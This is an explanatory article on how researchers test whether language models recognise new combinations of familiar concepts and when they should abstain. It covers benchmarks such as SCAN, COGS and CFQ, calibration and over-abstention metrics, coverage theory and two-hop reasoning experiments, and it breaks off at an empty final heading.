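# Can language models tell when a question combines familiar concepts in a new way?

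## What makes a combination new, and why new does not mean unanswerable

A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, and it answers questions by making such predictions. No training text contains every question that people will later ask, so models constantly receive questions they have never seen. Some are new because the training text had little or nothing about their subject, such as a small village or a novel that came out last week. Others are new only because nobody had combined their ordinary subjects in one question before. Whether models can detect this kind of novelty, and tell from it when to hold back an answer, matters in practice because a hallucination (a confident answer with no basis in fact or in what the model learned) reads just like a sound answer.

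It helps to separate atoms from combinations. An atom is a single concept, fact, word or rule that a model can learn by itself; a combination is two or more atoms joined in one query. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, pair the question of who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* with the same question about *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. Adding a further fact to each gives four queries:

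| | Familiar combination | New combination |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar atoms | Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*? | Was the author of *Pride and Prejudice* still alive when the Eiffel Tower opened? |
| Unfamiliar atom | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? | Was the author of *Starlight Reverie* still alive when the Eiffel Tower opened? |

The upper-right query shows compositional novelty, where the model learned the atoms but their combination was absent from training. Researchers can't be sure that no web page ever made this comparison, which affects how they build their tests. Jane Austen died in 1817 and the tower opened in 1889, so a model that has both dates can work out that the answer is no. The lower row shows topic unfamiliarity, where at least one atom is absent from training or rare there. If a book doesn't exist, a model can't work out its author by combining facts.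 A combination that includes an absent atom can't have appeared in training either, so "familiar combination" in this row means only that the pattern is familiar, in this case a request for the author of a named novel.

Experiments can easily confuse the two. If a model answers the query at the upper left and declines the one at the lower right, the strange title may explain the whole difference. Itai and colleagues change only the title within each such pair, so in those pairs they measure only the response to unfamiliar subjects. A test of compositional novelty has to keep the atoms fixed and change how they are combined.

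### Answering, detecting and abstaining

A model asked the question about Austen and the tower may answer it correctly. Correctly answering a question whose combination was absent from training is called compositional generalization. The model may detect the novelty, meaning that its confidence, internal activity or wording differs from what a familiar combination would produce. Or it may abstain, declining to give a definite answer because of ignorance or uncertainty.

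Success at detecting a new combination, answering correctly, or abstaining when appropriate implies little about success at the others. A model can correctly answer "no" without marking the question as unusual, and the user loses nothing. It can also detect the novelty and still answer wrongly, or decline for an unrelated reason, such as the question's length. Detecting novelty means judging how a question relates to the training data, but whether a model should abstain depends on whether its answer would be right.

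New combinations differ widely in whether a model can answer them. The question of whether Austen died before the Eiffel Tower opened can be answered from two well-known dates. The question of how many British prime ministers took office between those two events also has an answer, but a model that has to reply at once could well miscount, even if it has every fact it needs. The question of when Austen published her novel about the Eiffel Tower has no answer because no such novel exists, though every word in the question is familiar. The same is true of questions about invented technical terms built from real words. Abstention is right for the question about the novel, and for the one about prime ministers if the model cannot count them correctly. For the comparison of dates, it would be a needless refusal, meaning abstention on a question the model would have answered correctly.

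The standard account of abstention does not treat novelty as a reason to abstain in itself. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, bases the decision on whether the query is answerable, how confident the model is in its response, and whether the query and response accord with human values. (The last criterion covers policy refusals, which are a separate subject.) A new combination therefore calls for abstention only if it is also unanswerable or beyond the model's competence. The survey also counts a reply that refutes the query as abstention, so "Austen wrote no such novel" qualifies, even though it is the best-informed reply available.

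### How researchers build a test of new combinations

Testing any of this requires knowing what the model has already seen. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) points out that ordinary training corpora contain such varied constructions that it is hard to distinguish systematic generalization from memorization of many examples. Researchers therefore trained models only on small artificial datasets, a method he compares to studies that control how an animal is reared.

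Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, state the requirement compactly. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the set of atoms, $\mathcal{R}$ the set of rules for combining them, and $\mathcal{C}$ the set of combination types, each a choice of atoms together with a rule. A proper test then satisfies

$$\mathcal{C}_{train} \cap \mathcal{C}_{test} = \emptyset, \qquad \mathcal{P}_{test} \subseteq \mathcal{P}_{train}, \qquad \mathcal{R}_{test} \subseteq \mathcal{R}_{train}.$$

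Every atom and every rule in the test has occurred in training, and no combination type has.

SCAN (Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, 2018) pairs simple commands with sequences of actions, so "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. In one version, the training set contains "jump" only on its own, alongside composed commands with other verbs, such as "run twice", and the test set contains the composed commands with "jump". Another version does something similar with "turn left", and a third trains on short action sequences and tests on long ones. In COGS (Najoung Kim and Tal Linzen, 2020), the model translates English sentences into logical notation. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo, 2026) gives examples of the two kinds of gap in COGS. In a lexical gap, the word "hedgehog" is always a subject in training but appears as an object in the test.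 In a structural gap, phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects in training, but the test uses one as a subject, in "The pizza in the oven burned." The fairness of the structural items is disputed because it depends on coverage, the set of inputs whose answers one can infer from training examples by swapping parts seen to behave alike.

Both datasets depend on their makers' judgement of what counts as a new combination. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) replaced that judgement with a number. In its example, the training set contains "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test set contains "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" The two sets have the same atoms but different compounds, the paper's word for combinations.

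To do this at scale they wrote CFQ (Compositional Freebase Questions), a set of 239,357 questions that a program generates from rules. The model's task is to turn each question into a formal query that would fetch the answer from Freebase, a public database. Since the program records every rule it applies, the researchers can list the atoms of a question (the individual rules) and its compounds (the ways in which several rules link up within it). They then compare how often each item occurs in the training set $V$ and in the test set $W$. If item $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the training set and $q_k$ of the test set, the similarity of the two distributions is

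$$C_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\,q_k^{1-\alpha},$$

which equals 1 when the distributions match and 0 when they share nothing. Divergence is one minus this similarity, for atoms and for compounds separately:

$$\mathcal{D}_A = 1 - C_{0.5}\big(\mathcal{F}_A(V)\,\|\,\mathcal{F}_A(W)\big), \qquad \mathcal{D}_C = 1 - C_{0.1}\big(\mathcal{F}_C(V)\,\|\,\mathcal{F}_C(W)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{F}_A$ and $\mathcal{F}_C$ are the frequency distributions of atoms and compounds. Compounds are weighted so that a small one that nearly always appears inside a larger one isn't counted twice. Compound divergence uses the smaller exponent, $\alpha = 0.1$, because novelty depends mostly on whether a compound appears in the training set at all, and much less on how often. For example, if a single compound fills the whole test set but only 1% of the training set, the divergence is 0.37, whereas with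 $\alpha = 0.5$ it would be 0.90.

A greedy algorithm then builds the two sets one question at a time, always picking the question that keeps both divergences closest to their targets. For the hardest splits, called "maximum compound divergence" (MCD), Keysers and colleagues capped atom divergence at 0.02 and reached a compound divergence of about 0.7. They trained three standard architectures of the time from scratch. All three scored between 97% and 99% on a random split, but between 15% and 19% on the MCD splits, despite some 96,000 training examples. Across intermediate splits, accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. Compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, compared with 11% to 22% for differences in length. The most common error was to leave out part of the question. Given "Which female Spanish film producer was M3's spouse?" (M3 stands in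 for a name), the best system ignored "female". A user who sees only the answer can't tell that a condition was dropped. Keysers and colleagues did not examine whether the models' confidence dropped on new combinations.

Moisio and colleagues have since challenged the link between divergence and difficulty. They generated more than a hundred variants of SCAN, along with richer versions of COGS, and varied how many different constructions the training data contained. Models trained on more varied data generalized better across both lexical and structural gaps. The researchers note that this conflicts with the claim that compound divergence lowers accuracy. The findings may be compatible, because Keysers and colleagues split one dataset in different ways, while Moisio and colleagues changed what the dataset contained. A more varied training set could differ more from the test set and still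 improve generalization. In that case, compound divergence is a sound way to ensure that combinations are new, but a less reliable predictor of how difficult they will be for a model.

### What later models achieve

The scores from 2019 and 2020 are now out of date. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) puts the original COGS results at 96–99% on familiar structures and 16–35% on new ones. By 2022, Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, had reached 99.2% on COGS and an average of 95% on CFQ's MCD splits by prompting a large pretrained model to break each sentence into simpler ones and translate those in order. An earlier version of the technique had already reached 99.7% on SCAN with 14 worked examples. According to Mannekote (2024), in *Towards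 Compositionally Generalizable Semantic Parsing in Large Language Models*, the same model had scored only 16% on SCAN when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning without that decomposition. The model did not change between the two scores, so its knowledge boundary, the line between questions it answers reliably and those it does not, depends on the prompt too.

Size and further training have helped less evenly. Qiu, Shaw and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Impact of Model Scale for Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, tested models of up to 540 billion parameters and found that larger fine-tuned models (given extra training on the task) did no better on new combinations, and sometimes worse, except on CFQ. Fu and Liu's fine-tuned models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, scored 79–84% on the MCD splits and 81–84% on COGS, but only 12–23% on SCAN's long sequences. Those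 models are small by 2026 standards, so we can infer little from their scores about the strongest models. A high score from a frontier model wouldn't settle much either because, as *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (2026) argues, these tests assume a model trained from scratch on a controlled split, and a model pretrained on web text has probably met their simple English already.

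### Measuring detection and abstention

The usual measure of detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen member of another. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives a small example of three answers with confidences of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, where only the last is wrong. Both right answers have higher confidence than the wrong one, so AUROC is 1. If only the answer at 0.5 were wrong, one of the two right answers would rank above it and the other below, so AUROC would be 0.5, no better than chance.

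The groups can be right and wrong answers, or new and familiar combinations, and the choice matters. Lukovnikov, Däubener and Fischer (2021), in *Detecting Compositionally Out-of-Distribution Examples in Semantic Parsing*, were by their own account the first to test detection of new combinations directly. ("Out-of-distribution" inputs are those that differ systematically from the training data.) They trained small models from scratch on SCAN and CFQ and asked whether the models' uncertainty, measured by how widely they spread their predictions over possible next symbols, separated new combinations from unseen examples of familiar ones. For a single transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, the results on a scale of 0 to 100 were:

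| Test | Accuracy on new combinations | AUROC, new against familiar |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" | 0.4 | 99.5 |
| SCAN, "turn left" | 90.0 | 86.7 |
| SCAN, length | 0.0 | 79.8 |
| CFQ, MCD | 17.0 | 92.9 |

The model almost always failed on "jump", and its uncertainty reflected this. It always failed on long sequences, where the uncertainty signal was weakest. On "turn left", an abstention threshold that caught 90% of the new commands would also have flagged 41% of the familiar ones. The model got nine in ten of the new commands right, so at least eight of every nine new commands flagged would have had a correct answer. Averaging the predictions of five transformers raised the AUROC on this test to 98.5. That would spare most of the familiar commands, but a system that abstained whenever it detected novelty would still abstain on new commands that a single transformer mostly got right.

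AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Divide every confidence by a thousand and it stays the same, though the numbers have become useless to anyone reading them. Calibration is the agreement between stated or computed confidence and the actual rate of correct answers: as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, put it, a model that always gives a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. Expected calibration error sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

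$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

If a model gives ten answers with 90% confidence and gets seven right, then gives ten more with 60% confidence and gets six right, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, and the calibration error is their average, 0.1. *CALIBER* (2026) warns that a low error can mislead, because a model that states its average accuracy for every question looks calibrated even though its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong. For example, on a test with equal numbers of familiar and new combinations, a model might get all of the familiar ones and 40% of the new ones right. If it reports 70% confidence on every question, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't distinguish new combinations from familiar ones.

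The common measure of needless refusal is the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains. Wen and colleagues list it as the over-conservativeness score, and Itai and colleagues as the over-abstention rate. A model that receives 100 answerable questions, gets 70 right and 10 wrong, and declines 20 has a rate of 20%. But this rate includes questions that have an answer the model cannot reach. Suppose that, when made to answer the 20 it declined, the model gets only 12 right. Then 12 of its refusals were needless and 8 were justified. A stricter rate, which includes only the 82 questions the model could answer, is 12 out of 82, or about 15%. The difference matters for new combinations because many of them have an answer that one model can reach and another cannot. To calculate the stricter rate, an experimenter has to obtain the model's answers to the questions it declined.

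## Which unseen combinations can be inferred from training data

Training data determines the answers to some combinations it doesn't contain, but not to others. A method for telling them apart would show where a model has grounds for an answer before anyone asks it a question. *The Coverage Principle* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a method for a kind of generalization called pattern matching. When two fragments of input have led to the same output in every context where both have occurred, the learner starts substituting one for the other. The theory specifies which unseen inputs these substitutions can reach.

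### Swapping fragments that behave alike

Suppose every input is a sequence of $n$ tokens (here just arbitrary symbols) from a finite set $\mathcal{X}$, and a fixed function $f$ gives each input one correct output. The training data $D$ contains some of these inputs with their outputs. Pick some positions in the sequence, $I$, and two fragments $a$ and $a'$ that could fill them. Write $(a,c)$ for the input with $a$ at those positions and the context $c$ everywhere else. The contexts in which training contains both fragments are

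$$C=\{c : (a,c)\in D \ \text{and}\ (a',c)\in D\}.$$

The fragments are functionally $k$-equivalent if

$$|C|\ge k \quad\text{and}\quad f(a,c)=f(a',c)\ \text{ for every } c\in C.$$

The learner treats two fragments as interchangeable when they share at least $k$ contexts in the training data and give the same result in every one, so $k$ sets how much evidence the learner needs.

The substitution graph, $\mathcal{G}_{D,k}$, has a point for every possible input, seen or unseen. A line joins two inputs if swapping one pair of $k$-equivalent fragments turns one into the other. The $k$-coverage of the training data is then everything that a chain of swaps connects to a training example:

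$$\mathrm{Cover}_k(D)=\{\mathbf{x}\in\mathcal{X}^n : \mathcal{G}_{D,k}\ \text{has a path from}\ \mathbf{x}\ \text{to some input in}\ D\}.$$

According to the coverage principle, if a learner can generalize only by making swaps, the training data doesn't constrain its output outside this set.

Take four training examples:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| (a, p, x) | 1 |
| (b, q, x) | 1 |
| (a, p, y) | 2 |
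| (c, r, z) | 3 |

The fragments (a, p) and (b, q) share one context, x, and give the same output in it. With $k=1$, one shared context is enough to make them interchangeable, so the learner can infer that (b, q, y) gives 2 because (a, p, y) does. With $k=2$, it can infer this only if both fragments also give the same output in another training context. The learner can't infer the output for (b, q, z) at either setting. Training contains the pair (b, q) and the token z, but the only example with z begins with (c, r), and nothing links (c, r) to (b, q).

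For example, (a, p) might be "the capital of France", (b, q) "the home city of the Louvre", and x the question of which river runs through the place. Both get the answer "the Seine". A learner that also knows the mayor of the capital of France can then name the mayor of the Louvre's home city, even if it has never learned that both descriptions mean Paris. But a single shared context can mislead. If x asked which country the place is in, "the capital of France" and "the largest city in Provence" would get the same answer, and the learner would wrongly infer that Marseille has the same mayor as Paris. An input is inside coverage if swaps produce an answer for it, but that answer may still be wrong if $k$ is too low.

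Coverage depends only on the data, so a program can compute it without running a model, and Chang and colleagues released one. It records how every fragment behaves in every context, builds the graph and collects every point connected to a training example. For three-token inputs from a set of 50 tokens, the graph has 125,000 points. For questions in English, it would be too large to handle, and the researchers leave natural text and inputs of varying length to future work.

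### Accuracy rises with the number of shared contexts

To test the theory, Chang and colleagues needed a task with no regularities except the ones that swaps can exploit. They used a two-step function,

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3)=f_2\big(f_1(x_1,x_2),\,x_3\big),$$

in which $f_1$ and $f_2$ are random lookup tables. The first table turns two tokens into an intermediate result $b$, and the second turns $b$ and the third token into the output. With 50 tokens, each table has 2,500 entries. The researchers made 70% of the entries in each table available for training, which allows about 61,000 different inputs, and drew 10,000 of these as training examples. They then trained a small transformer with the GPT-2 architecture from scratch. It saw only whole inputs and final outputs, never the intermediate result.

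They graded each test input by the highest $k$ at which it stays inside coverage. Accuracy rose with this grade. The model learned well-supported combinations early, but its accuracy on weakly supported ones still lagged after up to 50,000 passes through the data. On inputs outside coverage, accuracy stayed at one in 50, the rate of random guessing, throughout training.

That last result is weaker evidence about new combinations than it looks, because every input in the out-of-coverage test set relied on at least one table entry that no training example had used. The tables are random, so no learner could have worked out the missing entry. Failure on these inputs, which each contain an unfamiliar atom, is closer to not knowing a fact than to failing to combine known facts. With 5,000 training examples, every test input whose entries were all familiar was already inside coverage at $k=1$.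 The experiment therefore shows graded success on new combinations and total failure on unfamiliar atoms, but it doesn't show what happens when all the entries are familiar and no swap leads to the answer, as with (b, q, z).

For abstention, how much support a combination has matters more than whether it falls inside coverage. A rare combination with one or two supporting contexts may technically be covered, but Chang and colleagues argue that such combinations are outside coverage in practice. They suggest this as a reason models have trouble with rare material in real data. To decide when to withhold an answer, a model would therefore need some measure of how much support a combination has.

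### Tighter clusters where the evidence is stronger

Such a measure might exist inside the model. At each layer and position, a transformer represents its input as a vector of numbers, its activations. Chang and colleagues asked whether inputs with the same intermediate result $b$ end up with similar vectors. Their score is the average cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) between inputs that share $b$, minus the average between inputs that don't:

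$$\mathrm{IICG}=\overline{\cos}_{\text{same } b}-\overline{\cos}_{\text{different } b}.$$

A score of zero means that the intermediate result makes no difference to how the vectors are arranged. Chang, Park and colleagues, in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, the 2026 conference version of the work, give the highest score for each level of evidence:

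| Highest $k$ at which the input is covered | Peak clustering score |
|---|---|
| Outside coverage | 0.00 |
| 1 or 2 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| More than 3 | 0.50 |

The clusters also help to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced a clustered vector with one from an input with a different intermediate result, the model's prediction shifted towards the output for that input.

So the activations differ systematically with the amount of evidence behind a combination. The experiments don't establish that a model could use this difference to tell whether an input has strong support (its activations fall in the middle of a tight cluster) or little support (they fall between clusters). The clustering score is an average over many inputs, and calculating it requires the true intermediate results. A model answering one question has only one set of activations and isn't given those results.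 The experiments also measured accuracy and clustering, but not whether the model's confidence fell along with the evidence. The mathematical proofs assume a learner that predicts confidently inside coverage and randomly or without confidence outside it. A direct test would train a probe (a small classifier that reads a property from internal activations) to estimate $k$ from a single input, and then check whether the model's confidence also varies with $k$.

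Researchers would have to choose the probe with some care. A common technique, the logit lens, translates intermediate activations into the words they most resemble. Chang and colleagues found that it missed these clusters in a model trained only on whole inputs. The logit lens detected the intermediate results only after they changed the task so that both steps used the same table and added examples of the first step alone to the training data. Finding no readable intermediate answer therefore doesn't show that a model lacks an organized representation of one.

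### How much data full coverage takes

A further question is how many training examples it takes before swaps can reach every new combination of familiar table entries. For the two-step task with $n$ tokens, Chang and colleagues prove that a learner confined to $k$-coverage needs about

$$N \gtrsim n^{c}, \qquad c = 2.5-\frac{0.5}{k},$$

examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The exponent is 2 for $k=1$, 2.25 for $k=2$, and approaches 2.5 as the learner demands more evidence. For $k\ge2$ they also show that the bound is tight, meaning that for some tasks a somewhat smaller training set almost certainly leaves gaps.

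A rough calculation gives the same exponent. There are $n^2$ possible pairs $(x_1,x_2)$ and $n$ intermediate results, so about $n$ pairs lead to each result, and swaps have to connect all of them. If training contains $N$ of the $n^3$ possible inputs, any given input appears with probability $p\approx N/n^3$. Two pairs then share a particular context with probability $p^2$, and they share $np^2$ contexts on average. When this average is small, the chance that they share at least $k$ is roughly proportional to $(np^2)^k$. Each pair has about $n$ potential partners, so it can expect at least one link when

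$$n\,(np^2)^k \gtrsim 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p\gtrsim n^{-\frac12-\frac{1}{2k}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad N=pn^3\gtrsim n^{2.5-\frac{0.5}{k}}.$$

The full proof uses the known result that random graphs of this kind become connected at about the point where the last isolated member gains its first link.

The researchers then measured how much data real models needed to reach 99% accuracy on new combinations, with token sets of 50 to 200. The data requirement grew as the number of tokens raised to the power 2.26 for the two-step task and 2.58 for a three-step one, so doubling the number of tokens multiplies the requirement by about 4.8 and 6.0 respectively. For the two-step task, the exponent stayed between 2.13 and 2.28 as models grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and it was 2.00 for Mamba, a non-transformer architecture. Any value between 2 and 2.5 would have fitted the theory for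 some $k$, so the result only loosely confirms it. The small effect of model size is more informative because it suggests that a larger model trained on the same data doesn't gain many more combinations through pattern matching, although 1.5 billion parameters is small by current standards.

### When one variable acts along two paths

Pattern matching has more trouble when the same part of the input is used at two steps. For example, a sales tax might depend on the product, the country and the year. The product and country determine a tax category, such as "reduced rate", and then the category, country and year determine the percentage. Bread in France and books in Spain may both be in the reduced category, but a learner can't swap one for the other, because the country is used again at the second step and the percentages may differ. It can only swap products in the same category within the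 same country. The evidence about "reduced rate" is therefore split by country instead of supporting one general concept.

Chang and colleagues built this structure into their random tables by letting $x_2$ affect the output both through $f_1$ and directly. On the plain two-step task with 50 tokens, accuracy on new combinations jumped to nearly 100% at around 20,000 training examples. On the two-path version, models failed to generalize fully even with 50,000 examples, which was close to all the available inputs. Scaling up to 1.5 billion parameters made no significant difference, and Mamba failed in the same way. One model reached 96% after 36,000 passes through the data, but its activations hardly clustered by intermediate result (a score of 0.01). They clustered more by the combination of intermediate result and $x_2$ (0.18). In the tax example, this is something like learning "reduced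 rate in France" and "reduced rate in Spain" as separate ideas.

Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate results before its answer, helps more with one of these two difficulties than the other. When the researchers trained models to produce the intermediate results, the exponent for the three-step task fell from 2.58 to 1.76, and the data requirement grew at almost the same rate for tasks with two, three and five steps. Writing out the steps turns a long chain into a series of single lookups. Chain of thought also improved accuracy on the two-path task, but the models still fell short of the perfect scores they reached on the plain task under the same conditions, and their representations still depended partly on $x_2$. Chang and colleagues suggest that this remaining difficulty may partly explain why language models struggle with complex planning, where one early choice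 can affect the outcome in several ways.

### New sequences of familiar operations

In all these experiments the task stays fixed and only the inputs change. People also ask models to combine operations, such as filtering a list and then sorting it. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) study sequences of operations that never occurred in training. They argue that many of these sequences aren't really new, because a different sequence in the training data does the same thing. They call this composition equivalence.

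One of their examples uses three operations on strings of letters: keep only the vowels, find the most frequent letter, and sort alphabetically. Applying them to "banana" in that order gives "a". Finding the most frequent letter first, then sorting, then keeping the vowels also gives "a". The two sequences agree whenever the most frequent letter is a vowel, but can differ otherwise. For "pepper", the first sequence gives "e" and the second gives nothing, because the most frequent letter is "p". A model that has learned one sequence can therefore answer many questions about the other without combining the operations in a new way.

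To measure the effect, Pruthi and colleagues trained small transformers either to give only the final output ("direct" models) or to write out the result of each operation ("step-by-step" models). Their cleanest test used six random letter-substitution tables, chosen so that no two sequences of them were equivalent. Direct models scored exactly 0% on unseen sequences of every length from two to six. They became nearly perfect when the researchers added an operation that does nothing, so that sequences could differ only in where it occurred. Step-by-step models were nearly perfect in both conditions. With the string operations, direct models' accuracy rose from near zero when no test sequence had an equivalent in training to about 80% when all did.

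The result depends on how strictly one defines equivalence. When Pruthi and colleagues counted two sequences as equivalent if their outputs matched on at least 1% of inputs, direct models scored 4% on test sequences with no equivalent in training. When the definition required a match on 95% of inputs, the models scored 84%, because many of the supposedly new sequences had partial equivalents in training. A benchmark that excludes only sequences with near-identical behaviour can therefore greatly overstate how well a model handles new combinations.

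The second factor in the study is module coverage, the extent to which each operation appears in the same positions and next to the same neighbours in training as in the test. (This differs from coverage in Chang and colleagues' sense, which concerns what swaps can reach.) For sequences of $L$ operations, with $T_j$ the operation in position $j$, the shift in position is

$$D_{pos}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} D_{KL}\big(P_{test}(T_j)\,\|\,P_{train}(T_j)\big).$$

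The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero if the two distributions match and grows as operations that were rare in a position during training become more common there in the test set. For example, if there are only two operations and each comes first in half of the training sequences, but one comes first in 80% of the test sequences, the divergence for the first position is 0.19. Like compound divergence, this measure compares frequencies in the training and test sets, but it applies to the order of operations. Accuracy fell steadily as the divergence grew, both for models that wrote out their steps and for models that answered directly. Writing out the steps therefore helps models less with familiar operations in unfamiliar positions than with sequences that do something new.

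Equivalent sequences also affected how step-by-step models reached their answers. On the string operations, these models often gave the right final output after wrong intermediate results, so their written steps were not a reliable sign that they had worked through the combination.

Pruthi and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a pretrained model, Llama 3 8B, to predict the output of computer programs. Its accuracy rose substantially when the fine-tuning data contained other programs for the same function, and only slightly when it didn't. Replacing the function names with random strings didn't change this pattern. The programs also differed in structure and the libraries they used, and the researchers don't claim that equivalence explains the whole gain.

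They conclude that a combination should count as new only if it does something that no training combination does. Their study measured failure on new combinations, not detection of them, but this definition also matters for detectors. A detector that flags every unseen sequence of operations would flag many that a direct model gets right because its training included a sequence that does the same thing. A detector that flags only new behaviour would predict the failures of direct models much better, but would also flag sequences that step-by-step models handle almost perfectly.

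### Answers from outside coverage

Coverage limits only learners that rely on swaps, and Chang and colleagues describe two other ways to generalize. One uses a general property of an operation. A learner that has inferred that the order of two tokens never matters can answer (p, a, x) from (a, p, x), even if p has never come first. Similarly, a person who reads that Anna is Ben's mother knows that Ben is Anna's child. Pattern matching can't make this inference without training evidence that the two forms go together, and language models often fail at such reversals, but the question is still answerable.

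The other way is to reuse one operation in several places. The random tables rule this out because $f_1$ and $f_2$ have nothing in common. In natural language, though, the same fact can serve as the first or the second step of a chain. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested models on pairs of facts, neither of which had been used in any combination during training. Ordinary transformers failed, while transformers that run their input repeatedly through the same layers succeeded. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, report a similar gain from sharing layers, and *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes a training objective that achieves it without changing the architecture.

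How a model represents its inputs can also reduce the amount of data it needs. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) considers images that combine two concepts, such as a shape and a colour, each with $n$ possible values. If a vision model represents every image as the sum of one vector for the shape and one for the colour, two combinations per value are enough to learn a classifier that recognizes all the others. With 50 shapes and 50 colours, that means 100 combinations out of 2,500. This task isn't quite comparable to learning random tables, since recognizing a red cube requires separating two visible properties rather than looking up an arbitrary result. But many real questions have regularities of this kind, and for those a model needs far less data than pattern matching would require.

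A system that abstained on every question outside coverage would therefore refuse some that the model could answer, and how many would depend on the model. Kohli and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer and a looped one on the same facts, so any rule based on the training data alone would treat them the same. A rule that declined the new pairs would be right for the ordinary transformer, but it would stop the looped one from answering questions it could get right.

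## When models know the facts but have not seen them combined

To give the birth year of the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, a model has to identify the author and then recall when she was born. This is a two-hop question, one that chains two facts through an unnamed middle item, the bridge entity (here, Jane Austen). In 2022, Press and colleagues found that models of the GPT-3 family often answered both single-fact questions correctly and still failed the question that joined them. They called this the compositionality gap. Let $K$ be the set of two-hop questions for which a model knows both facts, and $W$ the questions in $K$ that it gets wrong. Then

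$$\text{gap}=\frac{|W|}{|K|}.$$

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap for newer models that had to answer immediately. It fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% for the largest (405 billion), but the largest model did no better than the 70-billion-parameter one.

When a trained model knows the separate facts but fails to combine them, that doesn't show the combination was new to it. A correct answer also doesn't show that the model combined the facts. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born could answer "the United States" simply because the actress and the country turn up in the same texts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues give this example in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*,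 and therefore exclude questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. Training models on controlled text gives firmer evidence of what was new to them.

### Facts that occur only on their own

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person has six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, as well as one friend and one enemy. For half of the people, called the exposed group, the training text could also include sentences that combine two facts, such as "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford." The other half appear only in single-fact biographies. Their friends and enemies all come from the same half, so none of them serves as a bridge, the person who links the two facts in a combined sentence.

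The researchers trained a small GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) from scratch on this text. They then fine-tuned it on two-hop questions about three-quarters of the exposed people, and tested it on the remaining quarter and on the people whose facts had never been combined. They tried nine training mixtures, varying whether the combined sentences named the friend and whether they were in English or in a database-like notation. Five of them show the pattern:

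| Combined material in training | Two-hop accuracy, exposed people | Single-fact accuracy, never-combined people | Two-hop accuracy, never-combined people |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 97% | 1% |
| English, friend named | 2% | 89% | 2% |
| English, friend not named | 54% | 75% | 1% |
| Notation, friend not named | 71% | 40% | 1% |
| English and notation, both forms | 76% | 82% | 1% |

Single-fact accuracy fell in some mixtures, probably because the combined sentences left less room for plain biographies, but this drop doesn't explain the failure in the last column. When Karmim and colleagues looked only at questions where the model had answered both single facts correctly, it got none of the two-hop questions about never-combined people right in any of the nine mixtures. Models of up to 774 million parameters failed in the same way when trained without combined text, and a Llama-style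 model of the original size failed with every mixture. Updating all of the model's weights during fine-tuning raised two-hop accuracy on the exposed people to 99% but wiped out the single facts about everyone else.

The 76% is harder to interpret. The combined sentences covered the whole exposed group, including the people in the test, so the model may have read many of the tested combinations as statements and learned to repeat them. In the best mixture, the model could name a person's friend or enemy only 60% of the time, yet it correctly answered 76% of the questions that run through one of them, so it must have got some right without being able to name the friend or enemy involved. Three-hop accuracy stayed at 1% even for exposed people. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the combined text seems to teach associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.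 The experiment therefore gives good evidence that models fail on new combinations, but much weaker evidence that exposure teaches a model to handle them.

Larger models have a similar difficulty with new facts they learn late in training. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models failed to combine two invented facts, but could combine an invented fact with a real one from their original training.

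### Why the second fact matters more than the first

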